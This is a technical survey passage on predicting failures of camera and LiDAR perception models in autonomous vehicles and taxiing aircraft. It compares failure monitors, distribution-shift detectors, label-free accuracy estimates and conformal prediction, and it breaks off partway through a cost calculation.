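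A predictor can look for disagreement between the detector's output and earlier frames, a second camera or a second model. *Failing to Learn* (2017) compared a detector's boxes with those expected from earlier frames and with those from the other camera of a stereo pair. For one detector, the comparison over time flagged 1,335 errors and the stereo comparison flagged 1,509. Only 493 errors were flagged by both, so using the two together catches more than either alone. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, the second model is a large general-purpose vision network, and the warning depends on the angle between its representation of the image and the detector's. Removing the flagged images raised recall on people from 64.3% to 84.5% in the remaining images, at a false-positive rate of 5%. A vehicle can't discard the images it is warned about, so the gain depends on how it responds to the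 warning.

It takes less computation to run the same detector twice, once with random parts switched off, and compare the results. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) describes this approach and proposes another based on the boxes and their scores, using artificially degraded images to relate them to performance. The proposed method estimates performance over a whole unlabelled data set. An operator could use it to find out that a fleet's detector has got worse in a new city, but not to predict a failure on the current frame.

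### Per-frame mAP prediction

Rahman and colleagues' 2020 study is a useful early test because it moved both detector and predictor to unfamiliar data. They used Faster R-CNN with a smaller and a larger backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) to find cars and people. The classifier that flags frames with a low mAP received the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the backbone's last layer. With all three statistics, the AUROCs were:

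| Trained on | Tested on | Smaller backbone | Larger backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.902 | 0.846 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.820 | 0.795 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.856 | 0.825 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.696 | 0.587 |

The result depended heavily on the direction of transfer. When moved from KITTI to BDD100K, the predictor did better than one trained on BDD100K, possibly because the KITTI detector failed on images that were easily recognised as different, such as those taken at night. In the other direction, the predictor with the larger backbone did little better than guessing.

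The researchers also report that 52 to 66% of bad frames triggered a warning on familiar data and 79 to 82% on unfamiliar data, and they conclude that the predictor is especially useful in new surroundings. But these figures don't account for false alarms. With an AUROC of 0.587, a predictor that catches 81% of the bad frames will normally also flag at least 64% of the good ones. The researchers also gave the detector one point for a correct prediction, deducted half a point for a wrong one, and gave it nothing when it abstained after a warning. It scored higher with the warnings than without them.

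They expected crowded frames to be harder, so one of their baselines used the number of confident boxes as a warning signal. Its AUROC on KITTI was 0.128 with the smaller backbone and 0.110 with the larger, so the opposite rule, warning when there are few boxes, would have scored 0.872 and 0.890. With the larger backbone, the reversed rule beats every trained predictor in the study. It reaches only about 0.63 on BDD100K and at most 0.62 on unfamiliar data, so it isn't a good general predictor, but it shows that a high AUROC on one data set can come from simply counting boxes.

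### Recent monitors for cameras and LiDAR

*LFA* (layer feature attention) averages each channel in all four backbone stages and learns how much weight to give each stage. It predicts whether the detector missed at least one object. Its AUROC was 0.84 on KITTI and 0.72 on BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, and 0.91 and 0.80 with DETR. It had the highest AUROC in all four tests, but on BDD100K its lead over plain confidence scores was less than 0.02.

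Performance at a single warning threshold can look quite different. With DETR on KITTI, *LFA* missed 21% of the frames with errors, while a classifier using only the last layer missed 6%. With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, *LFA* missed only 3%, but its AUROC of 0.72 implies that it also flagged more than half of the good frames. A few apparent false alarms on KITTI were labeling errors, because the detector had found real vehicles that the annotators had left out.

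TRIM, a monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, reduces each LiDAR frame to five statistics per channel and processes four frames covering 1.5 seconds. Using four frames instead of one raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed road user, TRIM also flagged 75.9% of the frames without a miss, compared with 81.8% for the single-frame version. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss, so at that setting TRIM would warn on 79% of all frames, and fewer than one in five warnings would be correct. When set to catch half of the frames with a miss, it still flagged 24% of the others.

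In a separate test, a version of TRIM predicted misses in later frames. Its AUROC was 0.697 for frames 0.5 seconds ahead, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. Misses tend to persist from frame to frame, so some of this performance may come from detecting current misses rather than predicting new ones.

These monitors learned from real recordings. Their results suggest that even without a simulation-to-reality gap, predicting individual misses from activations is hard.

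### Inferring the detector's operating curves

Becker, Weiss and Hübner of the Fraunhofer institute IOSB chose an easier target in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*. Their method, DOBI, uses one unlabelled image to estimate a detector's average performance in the present condition at every confidence threshold.

The researchers started with 7,836 training images of people from COCO and applied 17 kinds of degradation, including noise, blur, fog, snow and compression, each at three strengths. With the originals, this gave 407,472 training images. The labels stayed valid because the degradations didn't change where people appeared in the images. The researchers ran an unchanged YOLOv10-Nano detector on all of the images and kept even boxes with very low confidence scores. For each of the 18 conditions (17 degradations and the clean images), they then raised the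 confidence threshold from 0 to 1 and recorded recall, precision and false boxes per image at each step.

These curves are the training labels. A small network receives the mean and maximum of each channel in three of the detector's layers and learns to output the curves for the condition the image came from. At run time, a system can use the predicted curves to choose a threshold. The threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from about 0.27 for clean images to 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones.

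The researchers tested the method on 85,800 versions of 1,650 other images. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true curves, where 0 is perfect. For the last column, they trained new monitors on 307 conditions with varied strengths and pairs of degradations.

| Predictor | Known conditions | New strengths | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average curve for every image | 0.121 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
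| Monitor using only confidence scores | 0.109 | – | 0.143 |
| DOBI, 16 points per curve | 0.044 | 0.060 | 0.089 |
| DOBI, 32 points per curve | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Recognise the condition, look up its curve | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.084 |

The look-up in the last row identifies the most likely conditions and averages their stored curves. Its first choice was right for only 76% of images, because it often confused conditions with similar curves, but it was still the most accurate method on known conditions. DOBI was more accurate on average for new combinations, mainly because it made fewer large errors, though the look-up was slightly more accurate for the typical combination.

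Averages also hide failures on new strengths. Every trained monitor did worse than the average curve on 9 to 12 of the 34 conditions with new strengths. Leaving a whole kind of degradation out of training was a harder test. In this run, the errors in the precision–recall curve were:

| Left out | DOBI | Average curve | DOBI trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.085 | 0.229 | 0.062 |
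| Fog | 0.098 | 0.181 | 0.054 |
| Glass blur | 0.161 | 0.099 | 0.051 |

The monitor did fairly well on noise and fog, but on glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels as frosted glass does, it was worse than no monitor. The best threshold for glass blur is 0.08, and the monitor was off by 0.11, so it chose about 0.19. That is close to the best threshold for ordinary blur, so the monitor probably treated the image as an ordinary blurred one, even though glass blur harms this detector much more.

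DOBI raised the average F1 score across conditions from 0.641 with the clean-image threshold to 0.660, where the best possible score was 0.662. But a single lower threshold for all images reached 0.654, about two-thirds of the gain. DOBI's improvement came from finding more people. Recall rose from 0.51 to 0.57, while false boxes rose from 0.15 to 0.33 per image. When the researchers instead set a limit of 0.1 false boxes per image, the uncorrected predictions led to more than that in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After calibration on validation images, no condition exceeded the limit, and recall was 0.46, compared with 0.44 for a cautious fixed threshold.

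DOBI doesn't predict which frames will fail. Every image in a condition has the same target curve, and one threshold per condition worked as well as one per image. DOBI therefore has the same limit as a condition-based predictor, but it needs no weather sensor and can respond to noise or a blurred lens.

Becker and colleagues also trained monitors on real BDD100K images, grouped into city, highway and residential scenes by day and night. They had first considered grouping by weather, but by day the detector behaved almost the same in rain, snow or cloud as in clear weather, and there were too few foggy images. The monitors' curve error for vehicles was 0.031, compared with 0.068 for the average curve and 0.037 for a monitor given only the image's brightness. For people, the figures were 0.036, 0.059 and 0.041. Choosing thresholds from these predictions raised F1 by only 0.005 to 0.006. Because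 these monitors were trained on real images, the test doesn't show whether a monitor trained on artificial degradations works on real images.

### Learning from earlier drives

Records from real drives can replace simulation if a vehicle repeats the same route. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, drove a route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, about 60 km in all, and recorded how well a camera-based pedestrian detector worked at each place. They used a LiDAR detector as the reference for the 70,000 frames instead of labelling them by hand. On a set with 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians, scores based on the LiDAR reference correlated strongly with scores based on the hand labels.

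Before there is any evidence about the detector at a place, every success rate *θ* is equally likely. After *k* correct results out of *n*, counting false boxes and misses as errors, *θ* follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. Suppose 7 of 10 past results at a junction were correct. The expected success rate is 8/12, or 67%, and the probability that the true rate is below 60% is 30%. If the car needs a rate of at least 60% and both kinds of wrong decision are equally bad, it should drive itself. If driving with a failing detector is three times as bad as an unnecessary handover, which counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.9 for driving and 0.7 for handing over, so the human should drive.

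One version of the method used all past results near the car's position and can predict failures before the journey starts. The other used only past images that looked like the current one, so at night it relied on night-time records. The table shows results for an older detector and a neural network (MS-CNN), with a required success rate of 60% and equal costs. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

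| Detector | Records used | Frames driven autonomously | Share of these with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | none (always drive) | 100% | 43% |
| Older | by place | 7% | 21% |
| Older | by place and appearance | 41% | 30% |
| MS-CNN | none (always drive) | 100% | 51% |
| MS-CNN | by place | 17% | 41% |
| MS-CNN | by place and appearance | 33% | 43% |

The records helped the older detector more. Gurău and colleagues suspect that MS-CNN found pedestrians the LiDAR detector had missed, so some detections counted as errors may have been correct. The predictions also changed too often to use directly. With MS-CNN and stricter settings, the car kept the same decision for only one metre on average.

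Such records capture causes that a simulator would probably leave out. For example, a particular bicycle rack on the route regularly caused false pedestrian detections, and the light at tunnel exits overexposed the camera. But the method can't make predictions for a street the car has never visited, and eight drives may not include any fog.

### When the predictor learns the filter

A more serious weakness is that a predictor trained on simulated images may rely on traces left by the simulation. Suppose its training set contains a thousand clear photographs, on which the detector mostly succeeds, and a thousand copies with computed fog, on which the detector mostly fails. The fog program leaves traces, such as perfectly smooth grey areas without camera noise, or hard shadows under thick fog. A predictor that relies on these traces will score well on held-out images from the same program,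 but may give no warning in real fog, where the traces are absent.

*Failure or Drift?* (2026), a study of software that works out a camera's movement from video, points out that an artificial effect can look like bad weather but disturb different parts of the image than real weather does, so the software that copes best with the effect may not be the one that copes best with the weather.

*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) renders the same drone scenes in clear and bad weather. This pairing stops a predictor from associating failure with particular buildings or backgrounds. But it also makes any trace left by the rendering an even better clue to failure, because the rendered weather is the only difference between the two images.

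Engineers can expose the problem by producing the same conditions with a second simulator or fog program and testing the detector and predictor again. If the detector fails about as often as before but the predictor's AUROC drops sharply, the predictor depended on the first program.

Real images are a stricter test. *Failing to Learn* trained its detector, tracker and failure classifier on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto, and the system performed better on KITTI's real images than in the game. That is encouraging, but the system predicted failures from disagreements between boxes, which carry little of the game's visual style. A predictor that uses pixels or early activations could more easily learn that style. Real test sets for bad weather are also small. Taylor and colleagues note that Foggy Driving has 101 images. If the detector failed on 30 of them, a measured AUROC of 0.70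 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.58 to 0.82.

Another test alters images without harming the detector, for example by adding fog only behind the furthest car. A good predictor should give no warning for these images. DOBI's results include a mild case of a monitor reacting unnecessarily. Its artificial fog left the detector's best threshold at 0.28, almost the same as for clean images, but the monitor lowered the threshold to 0.22 on average. This made the F1 score slightly worse than leaving the threshold unchanged, even though fog was among the training conditions.

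It also helps to calculate AUROC separately for each condition. If a predictor does well over all frames but no better than guessing among frames with the same amount of fog, it has only learned to recognise fog.

### Choosing between images and measured conditions

An image-based predictor can respond within one frame, without the lag of a visibility sensor that averages its readings. It can also respond to faults that no environmental parameter describes. Dario and colleagues added blur, noise, fog and brightness changes to 2,212 simulated runway images but left the aircraft's recorded position and attitude unchanged, so an ODD monitor that checks only those values can't detect any of the changes. A condition-based predictor is better for planning a journey because it can use a weather forecast.

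A rule such as "visibility below 180 metres" is easier to explain than a warning based on activations. The weights in *LFA* show which layer influenced a warning, but not whether the cause was fog, glare or an unusual lorry.

A condition-based predictor mainly needs sensors or a weather service, whereas most of the work for an image-based one is making and processing hundreds of thousands of images before it is used. TRIM's final network then takes 0.16 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor, and summarising the activations takes less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card. However, reading activations requires the supplier's cooperation, and comparing the detector with a large vision model requires running that model in the vehicle too.

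Both kinds of predictor are specific to one version of the detector. After an update, engineers using measured conditions have to repeat the tests and replace the values in the map, but they can keep the same sensors and look-up. A predictor based on activations may not even be compatible with the new detector's output. When Becker and colleagues moved from YOLOv10-Nano to two larger detectors, the number of activation features rose from 896 to 2,304 and 2,560, so they had to train new monitors. These again reduced the curve errors by 60 to 85% compared with an average curve. But the new monitor for one of the two detectors, YOLO11-m, set a threshold of zero on more than 99% of heavily pixelated images. Even with the system's minimum threshold of 0.001, this produced about 1.8 false boxes per image, a fault that the original monitor did not have.

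## Testing the predictor under distribution shift

Engineers usually test a new predictor on simulated frames held out from its training set. A good score shows that the predictor works in the conditions they simulated. A vehicle will also meet other conditions, so engineers need to test the predictor in conditions the training set doesn't cover.

### Six shifts and a test for each

| What changes | Example | Test |
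|---|---|---|
| Values of a known parameter | visibility of 60 m, when the simulations stopped at 100 m | hold out one end of the parameter's range |
| Combinations | fog at night, after simulations of foggy days and clear nights | hold out every frame with that combination |
| A condition nobody modelled | mud on the lens | hold out a whole type of effect, such as all blurred images |
| Places | a new city or airport | hold out every frame from one map |
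| Simulation to reality | real fog instead of computed fog | use real images with measured conditions |
| The detector | a retrained version | run the old predictor alongside the new detector |

A common shortcut is to shuffle all the simulated frames and keep a random 20% for testing. This tests none of the six shifts, because the training and test frames share the same visibilities, combinations, streets, rendering and detector. It also makes the predictor look better than it is. At 10 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres between frames, and 96% of the test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set. Assigning each whole scene to either training or testing removes these near-copies, but the test scenes still come from the same simulator with the same settings.

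The same shift can affect the two kinds of predictor differently. If mud on the lens lowers the detector's recall from 0.90 to 0.60, an image-based predictor may lower its estimate, but a condition-based predictor still predicts 0.90, an error of 0.30.

Testers should hold out each condition in turn and report the worst result as well as the average. The DOBI monitors, for example, did well on average at new strengths of degradation but badly at some of them.

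### Right order, wrong level

Suppose engineers build a predictor on computed fog and test it on 1,000 real foggy frames. For each frame, it gives a probability that the detector has failed. The tester sorts the frames by this probability into five groups of 200:

| Group | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Share of frames accepted, up to this group | Actual failure rate among accepted frames |
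|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% | 60% | 22% |
| 4 | 20% | 55% | 80% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 75% | 100% | 39% |

The predictor ranks the frames well, with an AUROC of about 0.78, higher than TRIM achieved on real LiDAR recordings. But it predicts an average failure rate of 15%, while the actual rate is 39%. This difference of 24 percentage points is the error of predicted performance.

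Calibration is a stricter test because it compares predicted and actual rates within each group. Errors in opposite directions could cancel in the average but would still show up in the groups. Here the predictions are too low in every group, by 8 to 35 points.

A warning also needs a threshold. If the vehicle warns whenever the predicted failure rate is above 15%, it gives no warning for frames in the first three groups. These groups contain 130 of the 390 failures, so the missed-failure rate is 33%. The other two groups contain 140 of the 610 good frames, so the false-alarm rate is 23%.

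The last two columns give the risk for each share of frames accepted. An operator who can tolerate failures in 15% of accepted frames can use the safest 40%. An operator who relied on the predictor's own figures would expect a 9% failure rate when accepting 80% of the frames, but the actual rate would be 30%.

Predicted failure probabilities that are too high or too low are easier to correct than a wrong ranking of frames. In this example, multiplying the predicted odds of failure by five brings every group to within about two points of the actual rate, and a modest number of labelled real frames would be enough to estimate that factor. This kind of adjustment doesn't help a predictor that gives the same score to good and bad frames.

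### Six detectors in mixed weather

Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, created a data set for testing new combinations of weather. They used AirSim to take pictures of a simulated city from a drone looking straight down. One training set of 1,000 images had no weather effects. Five more sets of the same size each had one strong effect (snow, dust, maple leaves, rain or fog), with the others set low. The researchers trained a DETR detector on each set and tested all six detectors on three further sets of 1,000 images in which several effects could be strong at once. These are the F1 scores:

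| Training images | Same weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effects | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The detectors score nearly the same in familiar weather, so those scores don't show that the one trained on clear images will do much worse than the others in unfamiliar weather. An engineer who assumed that each detector's score would stay the same would overestimate F1 by 0.12 to 0.53, and by 0.26 on average. These errors are a useful baseline because a predictor with larger errors would be worse than no predictor.

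The researchers also measured how different the training and test images look, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares image features from a standard neural network. They note that the fog training set is especially far from the test images. Yet the detector trained on fog did better on all three mixed sets than the one trained on clear images. This suggests that visual difference is a poor guide to how much performance will fall.

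Ngu and colleagues then tried to catch the detectors' errors with rules about properties such as the colour inside a box or the overlap between pedestrians and vehicles. The system discards any detection that a rule marks as a likely error. For the detector trained on clear images, this raised precision on the second mixed set from 0.16 to 0.54, while recall fell only from 0.14 to 0.13. The rules therefore removed about 85% of the false boxes, but 87% of the objects remained undetected because the rules cannot add missing boxes.

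The rules raised precision by only two or three points for the snow and dust detectors and changed nothing for the other three. This may be partly because the researchers had learned the rules from the detectors' own training images, on which the detectors make few errors.

### Misbehaviour predictors in simulated driving

Other studies test whether a monitor can warn before a simulated car crashes or leaves the road. The perception model in these studies is a neural network that steers directly from camera images, so the failure criterion applies to the whole car.

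*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor trained only on normal driving. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors from sunny drives and set the threshold so that about 5% of normal images would trigger the alarm.

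The tests of SelfOracle used three steering networks and three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator. Each network drove each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 runs. The conditions were sunshine, a day–night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and each kind of weather combined with the day–night cycle. An alarm counted as a success only if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended at least four seconds before the car went wrong.

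The best version caught 77% of the misbehaviours. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of the normal windows in sunshine, close to the intended 5%, but in 11.9% of those in the unfamiliar conditions. Only 28% of its alarms in those conditions came before a misbehaviour. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 56% of the misbehaviours. The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, which its results table doesn't support.

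Another version, which predicted each image from the ones before it, ranked cases almost as well as the best one (AUROC 0.915 compared with 0.924). But at the 5% setting it caught only 10% of the misbehaviours. It raised no false alarms in sunshine, which suggests that its threshold was far too high.

Replacing the monitored model can also change the proportion of alarms that are correct. SelfOracle receives only the images, so it can't adjust for how good the steering network is. It caught between 76% and 81% of each network's misbehaviours. But for the network that misbehaved least, 121 times, only 20% of the alarms were correct, compared with about a third for the other two, which misbehaved 196 and 209 times. If retraining makes a model more robust to rain, a monitor that reacts to rain will produce more false alarms.

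SelfOracle did nearly as well when it had to give six seconds' warning. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result because the simulated weather was abnormal for most of each run and worsened gradually. Signs of trouble were therefore visible long before the car failed.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with other monitors on 265 failures in the same simulator. Some failures happened in extreme weather or darkness and some in milder weather. Others happened in sunshine because the steering network itself was faulty, for example from poor training.

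One competing method, ThirdEye, raises an alarm based on attention maps, which show the parts of the image that influence the steering network. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off, and a deep ensemble runs several networks trained from different random starting points. Both base their alarm on how much the steering angles differ.

Each cell of the table gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of alarms that were correct. Both figures are averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

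| Monitor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |

SelfOracle did worst on the faulty networks, as one would expect from a monitor that detects only unusual images. It caught 82% of their failures one second ahead, 49% two seconds ahead and 41% three seconds ahead. It probably reacted to the unusual view from a car that was already leaving its lane.

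The ensembles may have benefited from the same effect. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for them and appear to have run these on recorded images from cars steered by other networks. If so, the ensemble's disagreement in the last column measures how unusual the recorded images were for well-trained networks, not the faulty network's uncertainty.

The near-perfect precision also deserves caution. The researchers chose each method's best settings and threshold using the test failures, whereas a manufacturer has to fix them beforehand. They say in one passage that they counted false alarms in sunny runs, of which there was one for each group of failures, but in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. The comparison still supports ensembles over the other methods, but it doesn't establish that an ensemble would give almost no false alarms on the road.

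### Detecting a shift is not predicting a failure

A monitor can also look for evidence that the data have changed, without estimating performance. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha et al., 2022) does this for an aircraft that taxis by camera in the X-Plane flight simulator. A small neural network takes two images, one from earlier taxi runs and one from the latest run, and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, the prediction is right half the time, however good the network is.

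The method converts the guesses into a score. After *n* guesses, of which *S* were right, the score is

*M* = e<sup>*S*</sup> / ((1 + e)/2)<sup>*n*</sup>

The score starts at 1. Each right guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. These factors average 1, so if there is no shift, the score's expected value stays at 1 and it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The system issues an alert at 100, and thirteen right guesses in a row from the start are enough to trigger it.

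Luo and colleagues used images from runs between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. as the past data, then supplied evening images in chronological order. Over 100 trials, their method raised an alert after 14 evening runs on average and never missed the shift. An existing method took 161 runs and missed the shift in 34 trials. In 300 further trials without a shift, the new method gave two false alerts, or 0.7%, within its guaranteed limit of 1%.

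The researchers also trained TaxiNet, the centreline network, on morning images and then let it steer the aircraft. It consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6.20 p.m. The new method raised an alert at 5.12 p.m. on average, and the slowest method raised one at 7.25 p.m.

The paper presents the early alert as a success, and it is one for an engineer who wants time to investigate. But the alert would be wrong as a prediction of failure for more than an hour, until the aircraft consistently failed. The data contained about 72 evening runs an hour, so the aircraft would taxi about 80 times in that period.

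The time of the alert also depends on traffic. With only seven runs an hour, thirteen runs take nearly two hours, so the alert could not come before about 6.50 p.m., half an hour after the failures had set in. Lower traffic delays the alert because the method measures how much evidence of change has accumulated. It does not change the aircraft's risk, which depends on how the network responds to the light at that moment.

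In a hardware test, a robot had to approach a docking target that the researchers gradually covered with white strips. The alert came in the 21st attempt, and the robot first failed in the 30th. This early warning is encouraging, but the method doesn't account for the camera network's errors, so the gap would have been different with a more robust network.

A perception model can also fail without any distribution shift, as when an object detector misses 5% of objects in familiar weather. In their survey of safety monitors, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) recommend judging monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs. They cite an earlier benchmark in which most detectors of unfamiliar inputs, judged this way, had many false alarms and many misses.

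### Estimating accuracy without labels

When an operator moves its vehicles to a new city, it soon has thousands of images but no labels. Several methods estimate a model's average accuracy from unlabeled images.

Average thresholded confidence starts with labelled images from the old conditions. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier is right on 90% of them. The engineer finds the confidence score that 90% of these images exceed, for example 0.62. If 78% of the images from the new city exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy there is 78%.

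This works if the new conditions lower the classifier's confidence about as often as they make it wrong. It fails if the classifier becomes confidently wrong, for example because a sign in the new city closely resembles a different sign in the training set. The method is also harder to apply to object detectors because a missed object has no score. An engineer can instead apply it to whole frames, using the scores of an image-based predictor, but the estimate then depends on how those scores behave after the shift.

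Agreement between models provides another estimate. Engineers train several models on the same data from different random starting points, and count how often pairs of them give the same answer. For some shifts, accuracy and agreement change along the same line. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of simulated images and 80% of real ones, and another pair on 94% and 86%. Each extra point of agreement in simulation then corresponds to 1.5 points on real images. If a model's accuracy is 92% in simulation, the same line gives 83% on real images. (In practice, the fit usually uses a scale that stretches values near 0 and 1.)

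The engineer needs no labels for the real images, but has to assume that accuracy follows the same line as agreement between the models. That assumption fails when the models make the same mistake. In the NIST team's real drive at 25 mph, all five detectors missed a partly hidden stop sign at the required distance, so their perfect agreement could not reveal the failure.

No method that uses only the new images and the model's outputs can estimate accuracy reliably under every shift. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new images show a grey shape in fog that a model labels as a car, and the model is right about the other 800. If the shapes are cars, its accuracy is 100%. If they are rubbish skips that look the same in the fog, its accuracy is 80%. The images and outputs are identical in both cases, so the method must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 10 percentage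 points in at least one of them.

Engineers therefore have to decide which kinds of shift they expect and test the estimate on labelled examples of them. Shift detection has the same limit. Luo and colleagues point out that someone free to choose any shift can find one that evades every detector, though they think such a shift is unlikely in practice.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a model's output and guarantees how often the truth lies within it. It assumes nothing about how the model works or whether its errors follow a bell curve.

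Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline. An engineer collects one labelled image from each of 99 taxi runs that the network was not trained on, and sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 0.8 metres, the engineer reports every new estimate as plus or minus 0.8 metres. The error on a new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than 0.8 metres.

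The "equally likely" condition is important. Statisticians call data exchangeable if every order of the data points is equally probable. Calibration runs in clear weather and a new run in fog are not exchangeable, because the foggy run is more likely to have the largest error. Successive frames from one run aren't exchangeable with a frame from another run either, so Luo and colleagues took only one image from each run.

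The guarantee also holds only on average over all runs. If 10% of runs are foggy, the margin could contain the true value in 95% of clear runs and only 45% of foggy ones, which still gives 90% overall. Engineers who need 90% in fog have to calibrate separately on foggy runs.

The total variation distance between two distributions limits how much a shift from one to the other can change the probability of any event. It is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. If the distance between calibration data and data in use is 0.3, an event with a probability of 90% in calibration could have a probability of only 60% in use. If the margin contains the truth in 90 of 100 calibration runs, the shift can replace 30 of the 100. In the worst case, all 30 come from those 90 and the margin misses the truth in every replacement, which leaves 60 runs where it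 contains the truth. If the shift replaced 30 runs at random, 63 of the original 90 would remain on average.

For camera images, this limit is often useless. Suppose a classifier can tell simulated images from real ones with 95% accuracy, given equal numbers of each. The total variation distance between the simulated and real image distributions is then at least 0.9, and a 90% guarantee falls to zero. The distance that matters for the margin is the one between the two distributions of errors, which may be much smaller. But measuring it requires labelled real images, and an engineer who has those can calibrate on them directly. Even nine real runs give a valid 90% margin if the engineer uses the largest of the nine errors, although coverage will vary a lot from one set of nine to another.

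### Reweighting the calibration data

Reweighting can restore the guarantee if only the shares of the conditions change. The engineer weights each calibration image by its condition's share in use divided by that condition's share in the calibration data. Suppose 4% of calibration images show fog, and the vehicle moves to a valley where 40% of images do. Each foggy calibration image then gets a weight of 10, and each clear one a weight of 0.625. The engineer chooses the margin that covers 90% of the total weight, with a small correction for the weight of the new image.

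Reweighting makes the data less informative, because 40 foggy images now account for 40% of the result. The usual formula for the effective number of images is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (40 × 10² + 960 × 0.625²) = 229

The 1,000 images therefore have an effective sample size of only about 229. If the calibration set contains no foggy images, computing the weight for fog would require dividing by zero, so reweighting cannot help.

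The method also assumes that errors within each condition stay the same. Simulated fog and real fog can cause different errors at the same visibility, so matching the share of fog doesn't correct for differences between simulation and reality. It also doesn't help with mud on the lens if no recorded condition represents mud. For image-based predictors, engineers usually have to estimate the weights with another classifier, which adds more errors.

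The X-Plane study used two conformal methods to detect distribution shift in simulation, so their guarantee limits false alerts and doesn't cover the aircraft's position error. SelfOracle's threshold isn't conformal, but it also depends on calibration data. Its false-alarm rate was close to the intended value in the sunny conditions used to set the threshold, and more than twice as high in unfamiliar weather.

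### How accurate predictors have been after a shift

Rahman and colleagues' predictor of per-frame mAP had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 on familiar data and 0.59 to 0.86 on a different set of real driving images. In simulation, the Bayesian model for taxiing aircraft detected 80 to 100% of the dangerous positions in new combinations of weather and time of day, and wrongly flagged up to 20% of the safe ones. In Grewal and colleagues' comparison, the monitors caught 75 to 100% of the failures in unfamiliar simulated weather, but the share of their alarms that were correct ranged from 12 to 100%.

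Fewer studies measure errors in the predicted level of performance. DOBI's average curve error was 0.056 at new strengths and 0.080 in new combinations. However, when the researchers left glass blur out of its training, a fixed average curve was more accurate than DOBI for glass blur.

The evidence supports an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.85 for ranking real frames after a change of data set. An average error of 0.05 to 0.10 in predicted performance is plausible when the new condition is a known one at a different strength or a different mixture of known ones. An unmodelled condition has no such range, because the error can be as large as the detector's loss of performance.

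These figures depend heavily on artificial shifts. Ferreira and colleagues found that most papers test monitors for shifted data by adding perturbations to test images. Some papers degrade images from standard datasets, others change the weather in a simulator such as CARLA, and others add effects to real driving images. Artificial shifts give testers control and labels, but a monitor may do well just by recognising the added effect.

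There is much less evidence on transfer from simulation to reality. The failure predictor in *Failing to Learn* still performed well when moved from a video game to KITTI, but KITTI contains little bad weather. The Udacity driving and X-Plane taxiing tests exposed their monitors only to simulated weather. A predictor built from simulated fog would need to be tested in real fog of measured visibility, with enough labelled objects to compare predicted and actual recall. By the Wilson formula, 100 independent objects at each visibility would give the actual recall to within about 6 to 10 percentage points, about as large as the errors the test would have to detect.

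## Acting on a warning during operation

A vehicle can respond to a warning by slowing down, keeping a larger gap, relying on another sensor, alerting the driver or stopping. If a forecast predicts failure before the journey, the operator can refuse to start it. Some of these responses take longer, and some have worse consequences when the warning is false, so they need different warning thresholds.

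### Choosing the action

Suppose a minute in which the detector fails and the car carries on as before has an expected cost of 100. Slowing down costs 5 in lost time and halves the harm. Pulling over costs 40, because it ends the journey and another car may hit the stopped vehicle, but it prevents the rest of the harm. If the probability of failure is *p*, the expected costs are:

carry on: 100*p*

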